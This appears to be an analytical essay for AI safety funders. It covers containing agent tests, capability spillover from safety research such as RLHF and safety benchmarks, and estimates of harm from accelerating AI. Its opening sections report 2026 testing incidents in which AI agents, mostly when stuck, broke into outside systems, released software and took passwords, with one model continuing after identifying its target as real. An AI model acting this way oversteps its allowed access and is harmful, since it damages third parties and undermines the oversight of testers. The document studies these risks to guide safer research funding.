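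Anthropic's first explanation was wrong in a way that favored its models. The error may not have been deliberate, since Anthropic was rushing to disclose, but it is a good reason to have someone else investigate. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of this kind of event could take weeks or months, so six days at OpenAI can only have been enough to begin one.

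Two developers and a government institute ran these tests, and philanthropic grants did not cause them. They show that a safety test can harm outsiders, but not how often a grantee's test would. The disclosed rates are little help in estimating that, because they range from six runs in 141,006 (about one in 23,500) to ten in 122 (about one in twelve). The two organisations that reported these rates used different tasks and mixes of models, and AISI had given every run internet access.

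A typical grantee is probably at lower risk than any of the three. Most outside researchers use the public versions of models, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in the July cases. The risk is higher for grantees with special access to unprotected models, as Irregular had. The risk will also rise for other grantees if OpenAI is right that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable, because anyone can run an open-source model without its developer's filters. A small non-profit is also unlikely to have a security team like the one that noticed unusual traffic leaving AISI's network.

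### What laboratory biosafety can contribute

Containment is the biosecurity precaution that applies most directly to AI safety grants. Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to work in an isolated environment, with no internet access unless the test needs it. A funder can ask the same of any grantee whose agents run commands. The funder should not accept a model's good behaviour as a substitute, because that behaviour can be inconsistent. One of Anthropic's models stopped unprompted after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most re-runs of the same situation.

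AI containment needs to be reassessed more often than laboratory containment. A room that is safe for work on a given virus will still be safe for it next year if someone maintains it. AISI judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Each approval should therefore name the model, and the grantee should need a new approval before switching to a stronger one.

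Biology funders also expect a qualified biosafety officer to approve the work. The AI equivalent is a person who didn't build the test and confirms, before each round of runs, that the environment is closed off the way the researchers think it is. Such a check might well have prevented the accidents at Anthropic, in which each company was wrong about the same connection.

The checker should also confirm that the task can be solved, because a badly designed test can make an agent more dangerous. This precaution has no obvious counterpart in a laboratory, where a badly designed experiment on a virus usually just fails. In all three organisations, agents behaved worst when they were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent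 to conclude there was no permitted solution. In two of Anthropic's July cases, the model couldn't reach its intended target and looked for another.

An accident is easier to stop with software than with a pathogen. An infected worker stays infectious after the experiment ends, but an agent can do nothing more once someone shuts down its run. What it has already released can keep working, though, as Mythos 5's package did, and stolen passwords remain useful until the victim changes them. Someone also has to notice the problem before anyone can stop it. AISI took an hour from the first alert to stop the activity, which had begun three days before the alert. A grant agreement should therefore require live monitoring and name a person who can halt the test without asking the lead researcher.

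Reporting needs the most adaptation, because people notice when a laboratory worker falls ill, but an incident involving AI agents can go unnoticed. Anthropic's January intrusion stayed unknown until August, when the company found it while gathering records for METR. A grantee who runs agents therefore has to keep complete logs, search them afterwards, and report any incident to the victims as well as the funder, since the victims may not know about it.

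## Finding the ways a safety project can advance AI capabilities

An AI safety project can handle nothing dangerous, pass every containment check and still help an AI company build a stronger or more profitable product. Biosecurity reviewers have no step for finding this harm because they look for dangers in what an experiment might release or reveal. If a virology grant helped the biotechnology industry move faster, they would count that in the grant's favour.

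AI safety funders can't assume that a useful result is purely beneficial. A very useful result could speed up AI development, and powerful AI might arrive before anyone knows how to control it. This could happen without theft or misuse if a company adopts the result for the purpose the researchers intended and its model sells better. A reviewer who looks only for misuse would miss this risk, so reviewers also have to trace how a result might reach the people who build AI, whether through a method, a benchmark, a person who changes jobs, or a demonstration that attracts money.

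### Methods that make models more useful

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. OpenAI used the technique to train ChatGPT.

Christiano, who led some of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, tells its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post from early 2023. He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with feedback from a computer program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The first project went surprisingly well. A language-model prototype that year did not look promising enough to scale up, but a larger team under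 Geoffrey Irving built a good deal of new software and completed a language-model version in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products, and some members went on to use it in them. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

Christiano expected RLHF to fail eventually, and he wanted to develop it so that researchers would work on those failures. People can't reliably rate actions whose consequences they don't understand, and a model might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. He hoped to build remedies on top of the basic method, such as having AI systems help the human judges or having two models debate in front of a judge. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical and therefore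 had no interest in how it might later fail, so he set out to show them that it worked.

A 2017 proposal for this work would not have mentioned a chatbot business, but a reviewer could have seen that the plan was a general way to get models to do what people want, that the researchers meant to try it on language models, and that it would reduce risk only if developers adopted it. Many safety methods depend on adoption, so a funder can't treat that alone as a warning sign. It's more useful to ask whether ordinary customers would notice the improvement. They would notice if a model followed instructions better, but would hardly notice a method that prevents one act of sabotage in 100,000 tasks.

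Testing whether a method works at all helps a company much less than making it cheap, reliable and easy to run on large models. A proposal that budgets mainly for that later work needs a stronger case for its safety benefits.

Christiano doesn't count every improvement to RLHF as safety research. He wants an argument that the work addresses an important failure, such as failures too rare to show up in the training data, or models that don't report something they seem to know. He also lists getting correct answers in fields where human judges can't easily check them. That would interest any company that sells an AI research assistant, so a project can meet his test and still have a large spillover into capabilities.

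### Benchmarks that become targets

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring them. Once it is public, developers can train their models to score higher on it, a practice known as hill-climbing. Benchmark makers often want developers to do this. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study of people who develop safety benchmarks, includes hill-climbing among the uses they intended. The same people were often unsure whether or how anyone used their benchmarks, so an applicant's assurance about how developers will use one is weak evidence.

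Hill-climbing on a safety benchmark can do harm if the score also rises when a model simply gets more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmark scores correlate with capabilities. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They computed the first principal component of those scores, the weighted combination along which the models differed most. This component accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score.

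For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models once by safety score and once by capabilities score, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings match exactly, around zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40% as low. Capabilities benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

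| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
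| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks on safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capabilities closely. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". GPQA's creators wanted questions hard enough for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but it turned out to behave like a capabilities benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of other safety benchmarks, uses GPQA as one of its two measures of what a model knows.

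These correlations show that capable models do well on a benchmark, not that the benchmark made any model more capable, so they don't measure spillover directly. But they suggest what a developer would gain by training for a high score. On QuALITY, the gain would probably be general ability. On the biosecurity part of WMDP, a developer has to remove dangerous knowledge or settle for a weaker model.

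A reviewer would struggle to guess the correlation from a proposal. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments about whether a topic was really "safety" predicted the correlations poorly. For calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, the correlation depended on the formula. In language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. Two applicants who both promise to "improve calibration" could therefore be offering very different things. Ren and colleagues also name grant applications as a source of the problem, because researchers seeking safety funding have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work.

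Later studies support the main finding and complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capabilities benchmarks than with one another. Tests of whether models refuse harmful or harmless requests were exceptions. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024, so they don't depend on the older models that *Safetywashing* covered. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, also tracks reasoning more closely than it tracks other bias tests. This score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

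Wang and colleagues found that, in benchmarks for AI agents, the correlation between safety scores and general capability could depend heavily on the scoring rule. In a test called R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each was unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. The headline score was also easy to game, since a model that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models tested.

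The correlation also changed with the number of models. It was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models, and 0.16 with 20. They ran each model once per benchmark and describe the analysis as exploratory, but a change that large is reason enough to distrust a correlation from a handful of models.

A funder who likes a benchmark proposal can first pay for a pilot, in which the grantee scores about 20 existing models and reports how strongly the benchmark's exact metric correlates with capabilities. This should be cheap, because Desai and colleagues have published their data for comparison. If the correlation is high, the project may still be worth funding, but the applicant should explain what a developer would get from training for the benchmark besides a safer model. A benchmark with a low correlation may still measure safety poorly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed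 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

Reviewers should also check what comes with the benchmark. A set of realistic, automatically scored tasks that an agent can attempt repeatedly can be used to train agents as well as test them. Reviewers can usually tell from the list of planned outputs whether the project will include one.

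Forecasting models' abilities is closely related to benchmarking and raises a similar worry. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research by how much each could reduce severe harm and how far $10 million over two years would advance it. The study of how new abilities emerge as models grow ranked highest. One respondent worried that dual-use gains in capabilities could offset its safety benefits, and suggested supporting independent researchers and academic laboratories working with the most advanced models.

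This evidence is thin because it is one person's comment, and the area's first-place ranking rests on three ratings of importance and four of tractability, from a survey that 53 of 515 invited researchers answered. The reasoning is still sound, because a company deciding what to train next would also want to know which abilities more computing power will bring. A reviewer can ask whether the forecasts would help a regulator prepare for a new ability or mainly help a developer reach it.

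### People who change jobs

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues includes Epoch AI, a non-profit that has received money from Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, among its examples of funded forecasting work. When Epoch announced its founding in 2022, it said its purpose was to support AI strategy and improve forecasts of AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of its seven founding members, launched a company called Mechanize with two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, though Barnett had already left Epoch, according to Fortune. Mechanize set out to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that would allow AI to automate the whole economy.

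Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, responded by calling Besiroglu a traitor. Others worried that people with ties to safety funders were starting a company that would advance capabilities, as they thought had happened with Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch and not Mechanize, but Epoch's work on measuring AI progress was good preparation for a company that builds benchmarks and training data.

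A funder could not have predicted this from Epoch's stated purpose. But a reviewer could have noticed that measuring AI progress is useful to people who want more of it, and that people interested in the subject don't necessarily want to slow it down. Some critics concluded that Epoch should have avoided projects with obvious commercial uses. Others thought it should have hired more carefully. The second remedy has a serious drawback, because a forecasting group that hires only people who expect powerful AI soon will probably produce bad forecasts. One of Mechanize's founders has estimated that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, is 30 to 40 years away. That view is unusual among people who worry about AI risk, and a forecasting group has good reason to hear it.

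Training programmes affect the careers of far more people than one start-up does. They teach skills, such as running experiments on language models, that are useful both to safety teams and to teams building the next product. Grantmakers in the field acknowledge that some of the people they support go on to companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and disagree about whether that is good. The employer alone is weak evidence of whether someone's work advances capabilities, since both companies also employ safety researchers.

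A proposal for a training programme should list what earlier participants do now, by role as well as employer, and include the number the organisers could not trace. People who have left the field are less likely to answer a survey from the programme that trained them, so a high share of safety jobs among those who replied may overstate how many participants work in safety. The reviewer can also look at what the course teaches. Almost any AI company can use the skill of training large models efficiently, but fewer can use the skill of writing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

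The funder then has to consider what participants would have done otherwise. Some would have joined an AI company anyway, with less interest in safety. One researcher who evaluates grants for a safety fund knows people who interviewed for capabilities teams because they wanted a stable job near safety work and nothing else was open. If that is common, refusing to fund safety jobs sends more people to those teams. A few cases can't show how common it is, and a funder can learn more by asking rejected applicants what they did next.

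### Demonstrations that attract money

Safety researchers often demonstrate what AI can do in order to warn people, but the same demonstration may also attract investors. Although ChatGPT was a product rather than a warning, it shows how large an effect a public demonstration can have. Christiano attributes its impact mainly to surprise. Few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3 in 2020 until OpenAI released one that anyone could talk to. One critic of his post guessed that the release added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought it unreasonable to credit ChatGPT with the whole sum, arguing that the public would have noticed the progress eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

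Warnings about advanced AI can attract money to its development, even when no experiment is involved. A grantmaker who worries about this gives the example of DeepMind, whose founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were concerned about the safety of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first funder. DeepMind is now part of Google and one of the leading AI developers.

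The reviewer can look at what a proposed demonstration would show and to whom. Showing a model deceiving its overseer is unlikely to attract investment. Showing an agent completing a week's office work without help would warn a labour ministry, but it would also advertise the agent's abilities to everyone else. Some projects also have to develop better tools or instructions to get the best performance out of a model, and other people can reuse these once they know about them. The applicant should name the people the project needs to convince. If they are a few dozen officials, a private briefing may be enough, though choosing one is partly a decision about publication.

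### Whether safety research speeds up AI much at all

Christiano argues that incidental gains from safety research generally make up a small part of AI progress, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra person working on AI at the same time adds less than the one before. He also argues that the more commercially important a technique becomes, the more certain it is that somebody else would have developed it. He accepts that these arguments can fail because of the details of a particular case.

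The grant evaluator who knew of people interviewing for capabilities teams similarly thinks that most of the capabilities advances people blame on the safety community, such as GPT-3, came from members who were working on capabilities directly. The evaluator guesses that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that contributes by accident, but makes one exception for people who did applied work on RLHF.

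Christiano's critics focus on that exception. The critic who proposed the $10 billion figure had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, because earlier chatbots were hard to control and embarrassed their makers. The critic recalls, perhaps with some details wrong, that Christiano and others replied that if RLHF were so commercially valuable, researchers with commercial aims would already be working on it. After ChatGPT succeeded, the critic saw RLHF as its only substantial difference from GPT-3, and noted that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have built its own version was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

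Christiano disagrees about the cause. In the comparisons he had seen, the versions of OpenAI's model with and without RLHF differed only modestly, and he thinks training a model on well-written sample conversations would have had much the same effect. He is also confident that John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or a technique as good. The critic replied that Schulman cares about safety too, so his team's work is weak evidence of what purely commercial researchers would have done. A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved so badly that the critic called it commercially unviable. It apparently lacked RLHF, which would support the critic's case, but that was an outsider's guess.

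The critics have the stronger argument about what researchers could foresee. The people closest to RLHF expected it to matter little commercially, but it went into the most successful AI product of its day. Christiano may still be right that a substitute would soon have come along. In a footnote he added long afterwards, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had made him one of the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though he thought he had sped it up by only a few days. The small-share argument is a fair starting point for an ordinary grant, but it is a poor guide to a method that could improve every language model, because one such method may account for more spillover than all the funder's other grants combined.

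Another critic argued to Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, the researchers did harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters. That is a good answer, but it applies to the spillover as much as to the benefit. An applicant can't assume that nobody else would do the work soon when claiming the benefit, then assume that somebody would when dismissing the spillover. The funder should record one estimate of when others would do the same work and use it to judge both.

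Christiano finds the objection about timing most compelling. He had expected follow-up methods such as debate to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about 100 times larger than he expected. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on something that worked at a smaller scale. A reviewer can look for the same gap in a new proposal. If a company could use the method today but the safety benefit depends on follow-up work that needs much larger models, the spillover will come first, and the benefit may come too late to justify it.

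## Estimating the harm from acceleration

When a reviewer finds that a safety project could speed up AI development, the funder has to judge whether the likely speed-up is large enough to matter. Epidemiologists have estimated the harm from risky virus research by multiplying the chance of an accident by the number of people it would kill. An AI funder can use the same method but has almost no data for the calculation.

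### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated how many deaths to expect from one laboratory working for one year on flu strains that are deadly and easy to catch. It used the calculation to illustrate what a full risk assessment should contain, and supported the pause in US funding until a proper process for such assessments existed.

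The estimate starts from accident reports at American laboratories that handle dangerous agents. These laboratories had recorded four staff infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. Simple models put the chance that one infected worker would start a worldwide outbreak at 5% to 60%. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was about 7 billion at the time of the estimate. The estimate uses two death rates among infected people: 60%, close to the recorded rate for H5N1 bird flu, and 1% for a much weakened version.

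| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker is infected, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Deaths in the pandemic, as published | 2 million | 1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths, per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

The published figure of 2 million deaths looks like a misprint. The lowest inputs (24% of 7 billion people, of whom 1% die) give about 17 million. The final result is still right, because 0.01% of 17 million is roughly 2,000. The highest inputs give 1.6 billion deaths, slightly more than the published 1.4 billion.

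Lipsitch and Inglesby also used records from the laboratories of a US government infectious disease institute, where staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 full-time years. On that basis, one person working full-time for a year would cause between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths.

They wrote that their estimates might be too high because most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra protections, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The estimates might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, but the calculation leaves out infections in those laboratories.

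Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam whose laboratory had made H5N1 transmissible between ferrets, reached a very different answer from the same American records. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he pointed out that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he assumed fewer than one infection per 70,000 worker-years. He divided this rate by ten to account for his laboratory's airtight cabinets, training and rule that people handle animals in pairs, then reduced it by 65% for vaccination and by a further 80% for prompt antiviral treatment. For ten workers, this came to less than one infection every million years.

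Fouchier adjusted the chance of further spread in the same way. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would leave the worker with at most one contact, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets. Multiplying all the factors together, he estimated that an infected worker would pass the virus to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. The ethics review *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Daniel Rozell's remark that this is more than twice the known age of the universe.

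Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) disputed almost every step of Fouchier's estimate. Even with no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.15% by the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of years observed), only a little below their own 0.2%. They called the factor of ten for safety and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary, and thought vaccination and treatment would reduce infectiousness by a factor of five to eight at most. The accident rate also came partly from workers who already had vaccines and drugs, so Fouchier had counted those protections twice. And in three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had unknowingly sent dangerous material out of containment, so the original laboratory's precautions could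 not have protected the people who received it.

They also thought Fouchier was inconsistent. He had justified the ferret experiments as a way to learn which viruses might threaten people, but now argued that ferret-adapted strains would probably spread poorly in people. If only a quarter of the strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter of the original estimate, and they still considered that exceptionally high. But health officials who treated the same mutations as a warning sign would be responding to a harmless strain three times out of four.

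The reply is more convincing than Fouchier's estimate. Three of his round numbers (10, 100 and 100) multiply to 100,000, and he measured none of them in his own laboratory. The safeguards they represent also tend to fail together, because a laboratory that doesn't notice an infection won't treat or quarantine anyone. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field and received funding for it. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for people with no stake in the outcome to direct such assessments, and this dispute is a good reason to do so.

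*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes a later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the annual chance that an accident in this kind of research would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States. This is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, which was for a single laboratory, but far higher than Fouchier's.

Only the first number in the chain, the infection rate, comes from counting laboratory accidents. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that American laboratories reported 639 releases between 2004 and 2010, of which 11 involved infections. Nobody died and none of the infected workers passed the disease on, so the later numbers come from models, past pandemics or judgement. The count is still useful for catching badly wrong estimates of the infection rate, and it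 improves with each year of reporting.

### The ChatGPT estimate

The nearest equivalent for AI is the 2023 exchange between Christiano and the critic who credited ChatGPT with $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano objected that this reasoning attributed too much to single events. He said that OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's money and the release of GPT-3 had also mattered, and that all these causes together couldn't explain more than the total variation in investment. He asked how much money would go into AI in 2023, and how much that sum could have varied.

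The critic guessed total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside large ones such as Google and Microsoft. The critic thought investment might vary by half from year to year, and that successful products might account for half of that variation. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that.

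Christiano had not realised that the critic was defining investment so broadly, and learning this settled much of the argument. Ten billion dollars is only 2% to 5% of the critic's total, and Christiano was willing to accept an effect of that size. He also corrected part of his own objection, since the variances of independent events add up rather than the sizes of their effects. If the typical overall swing in investment were $100 billion, 100 independent events could each move it by $10 billion.

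Another commenter thought the total was too high. An extra $50 billion at one company would pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, and the commenter guessed that all the large companies together would invest about $50 billion. Adding the critic's $100 billion for new companies gives a total of $150 billion, which would make ChatGPT's share nearly 7%.

Christiano then guessed that a lasting 2% to 5% rise in total investment would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one to two weeks, and that a rise lasting only one year would bring it forward by less than a week. If progress were proportional to spending, a one-year rise of that size would save 1 to 2.6 weeks, so he was assuming that additional spending produces less progress per dollar than average spending. Overall, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

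The critic's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, for three reasons. First, much of the new money would go directly into building general AI, which the critic thought made it three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, though the critic said they were hugely uncertain about the multiplier. Second, the critic saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, which raises the average. Third, the critic expected the extra investment to last.

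These figures are for the release of ChatGPT, so they are too high for the human-feedback research behind it. The critic credited that research with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano later guessed that all his work at OpenAI had an effect of only a few days.

### A grant with a small chance of a large effect

Suppose a funder thinks that a proposed project has a 1% chance of speeding up AI as much as ChatGPT did. A week has 168 hours, so Christiano's one to four weeks is 168 to 672 hours, and 1% of that is about 2 to 7 hours. The critic's 8 to 16 weeks gives about 13 to 27 hours. The answer changes in proportion to the chance:

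| Chance of an effect as large as ChatGPT's | Using Christiano's range | Using the critic's range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 to 40 minutes | 1.3 to 2.7 hours |
| 1% | 2 to 7 hours | 13 to 27 hours |
| 10% | 17 to 67 hours | 6 to 11 days |

The largest figure in the table is 1,600 times the smallest, a wider spread than that between Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest and highest estimates of deaths. Most of the spread comes from the first column, which neither Christiano nor his critic discussed. That column is hard to estimate from past grants because human feedback is almost the only case people cite, and they cite it for its unusually large effect. If it was the one such success among several hundred comparable projects, the chance of a typical project having such an effect is well below 1%. For a new method that could improve every language model, there are too few comparable projects to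 estimate the chance this way.

The funder should avoid discounting the same thing twice, as Fouchier did with vaccination. Christiano's figure of one to four weeks already allows for the likelihood that another product would soon have caused a similar surprise. A funder who halves that figure because somebody else would have released a chatbot counts that likelihood twice.

Nearly every input to this estimate is a guess. Company accounts could show roughly how much money went into AI in 2023, but not how much would have gone in without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe a world without it, so nobody can check the $10 billion, the conversion into weeks or the multiplier of three to five. A virologist can wait for another 2,000 laboratory-years of reports and check whether 0.2% still looks right. No similar count is possible for acceleration, because advanced AI will have a single arrival date with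 thousands of causes. The testing accidents of 2026 can be used to estimate how often AI agents break into computers, but not how much sooner a research result made those agents possible.

### What an hour is worth

Biologists calculate the harm in deaths, but the AI calculation gives only hours of acceleration. To compare those hours with a grant's benefits, the funder needs to know how much danger each hour adds.

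In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts a value on time by modeling an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate software engineering to when it surpasses top human experts in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and ends in a loss of human control with 75% probability. Gan takes both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as assumptions. He also reports results for a 25% probability of losing control.

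The danger in any month has two parts. One is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, which grows with every month of use. The other is the danger of training a stronger model, which depends on how far abilities advance and not on how long that takes. Safety knowledge reduces both:

danger per month = (danger from use + danger per step forward × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Adding up the danger over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For a 75% probability, H is about 1.39. In the companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates that one more month of delay would lower H by 0.083 in this scenario, which would reduce the probability from 75% to about 72.8%.

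A month has about 730 hours, so each hour of acceleration would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 0.003 percentage points. A grant that brings advanced AI forward by 2 to 7 hours would then raise it by 0.005 to 0.02 points, and one that brings advanced AI forward by 13 to 27 hours would raise it by 0.04 to 0.08 points. If losing control meant the death of all 8 billion people alive, a single grant would cause between 400,000 and 6 million expected deaths, which could look worse than a year of work on the most dangerous flu strains.

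That number is not a reliable guide for funders. It multiplies a guessed chance by a guessed delay and an assumed probability of catastrophe. A loss of control also might not kill everyone. Gan estimated the value of a month during the takeoff period, whereas a grant made now would mostly make that period start sooner.

The model does allow a simpler comparison that needs no probability of catastrophe. In the model, delay helps because safety researchers use the extra time, so acceleration takes working time away from the whole field. If 1,000 people work full-time on AI safety, losing seven hours would remove about four-fifths of one person's working year (1,000 × 7 ÷ 8,760, the number of hours in a year). Losing 27 hours would remove about three years of one person's work.

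A grant that pays three researchers of average productivity for a year would therefore do more good than harm under Christiano's range and roughly break even at the top of the critic's range. If the chance of a ChatGPT-sized effect were 10%, the harm at the top of the critic's range would equal about 31 years of one person's work, and the same grant would do far more harm than good. This estimate is crude, but a funder can use it to see which assumption changes the answer.

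### Whether earlier is always worse

The calculations so far assume that AI is more dangerous if it arrives earlier. The main argument for this is that safety research takes time, and no amount of money can fully replace that time. In Gan's main scenario, slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new ability arrives. This benefit is more than five times as large as the added danger from using each model for longer.

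The critic was more worried about the race between Microsoft and Google than about weeks of acceleration, because both companies seemed less careful than the leading AI laboratories and would probably make regulation harder. Christiano also thought that new entrants probably mattered more than timing. Gan's companion paper supports them. In it, three racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Adding companies generally makes each one race harder. If this is roughly right, a grant that helps a new competitor enter the race could do far more harm than one would estimate from its hours of acceleration alone.

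Acceleration could also be neutral or even good. Gan's model allows for this because slower progress means people live with each dangerous model for longer. If safety research were only a tenth as productive as in his main scenario, taking computing power from capability research would do more harm through this added exposure than good through the extra time. The two effects are equal at about 16% of the assumed productivity. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only add danger. Gan also cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who found that faster technological progress can lower total risk if standing still is also dangerous.

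Surprising progress can also frighten people into acting. One commenter in the 2023 exchange suggested that a rapid series of breakthroughs would increase public support for regulation, and that large companies might favour rules that cost their smaller rivals more. If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have caused the same surprise less than four months later, ChatGPT mostly made that surprise come sooner and gave governments a little more warning.

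By September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development and using the time gained for safety research. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed that regulators set a monthly limit on risk and minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development.

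These proposals make the critic's argument stronger than it was in 2023, though they don't prove that acceleration is harmful. If people can agree on a slowdown, there will be a plan for using the time. The public alarm that was supposed to make acceleration useful has so far produced an accord with no penalties and no limit on the pace of AI development. The sensible default for a funder is to count acceleration as a harm, though a small one for most grants. Gan's scenario allows a delay of up to a year, which is more than 300 times as long as the 27 hours in the worked example.

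An applicant who claims that acceleration would be harmless or helpful should have to explain why. The fact that progress will continue anyway is a reason to expect a smaller speed-up, but a smaller speed-up could still do harm. The applicant would make a stronger case by identifying a danger that earlier AI would end sooner, or by showing that safety researchers couldn't use the extra time they would have without the speed-up.

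### How much spillover changes the result

Some cases in Gan's compute model include capabilities spillover, so each unit of computing power spent on safety also counts as 0.2 units of capability research. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% with customers. Gan then looks for a fixed division that lowers the risk without reducing customers' service by more than a set amount. When customers can use all the computing power that capability research frees up at the end of the takeoff period, his rule raises safety's share to 14.5%, and the whole increase comes from customers' share.

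Nearly tripling safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58.05% without spillover and to 58.68% with it. Spillover therefore offsets only 0.63 of the roughly 17 percentage points of reduction. When Gan assumes that safety research benefits from growth in total computing power, the risk is 35.23% without spillover and 36.18% with it, a difference of 0.95 points.

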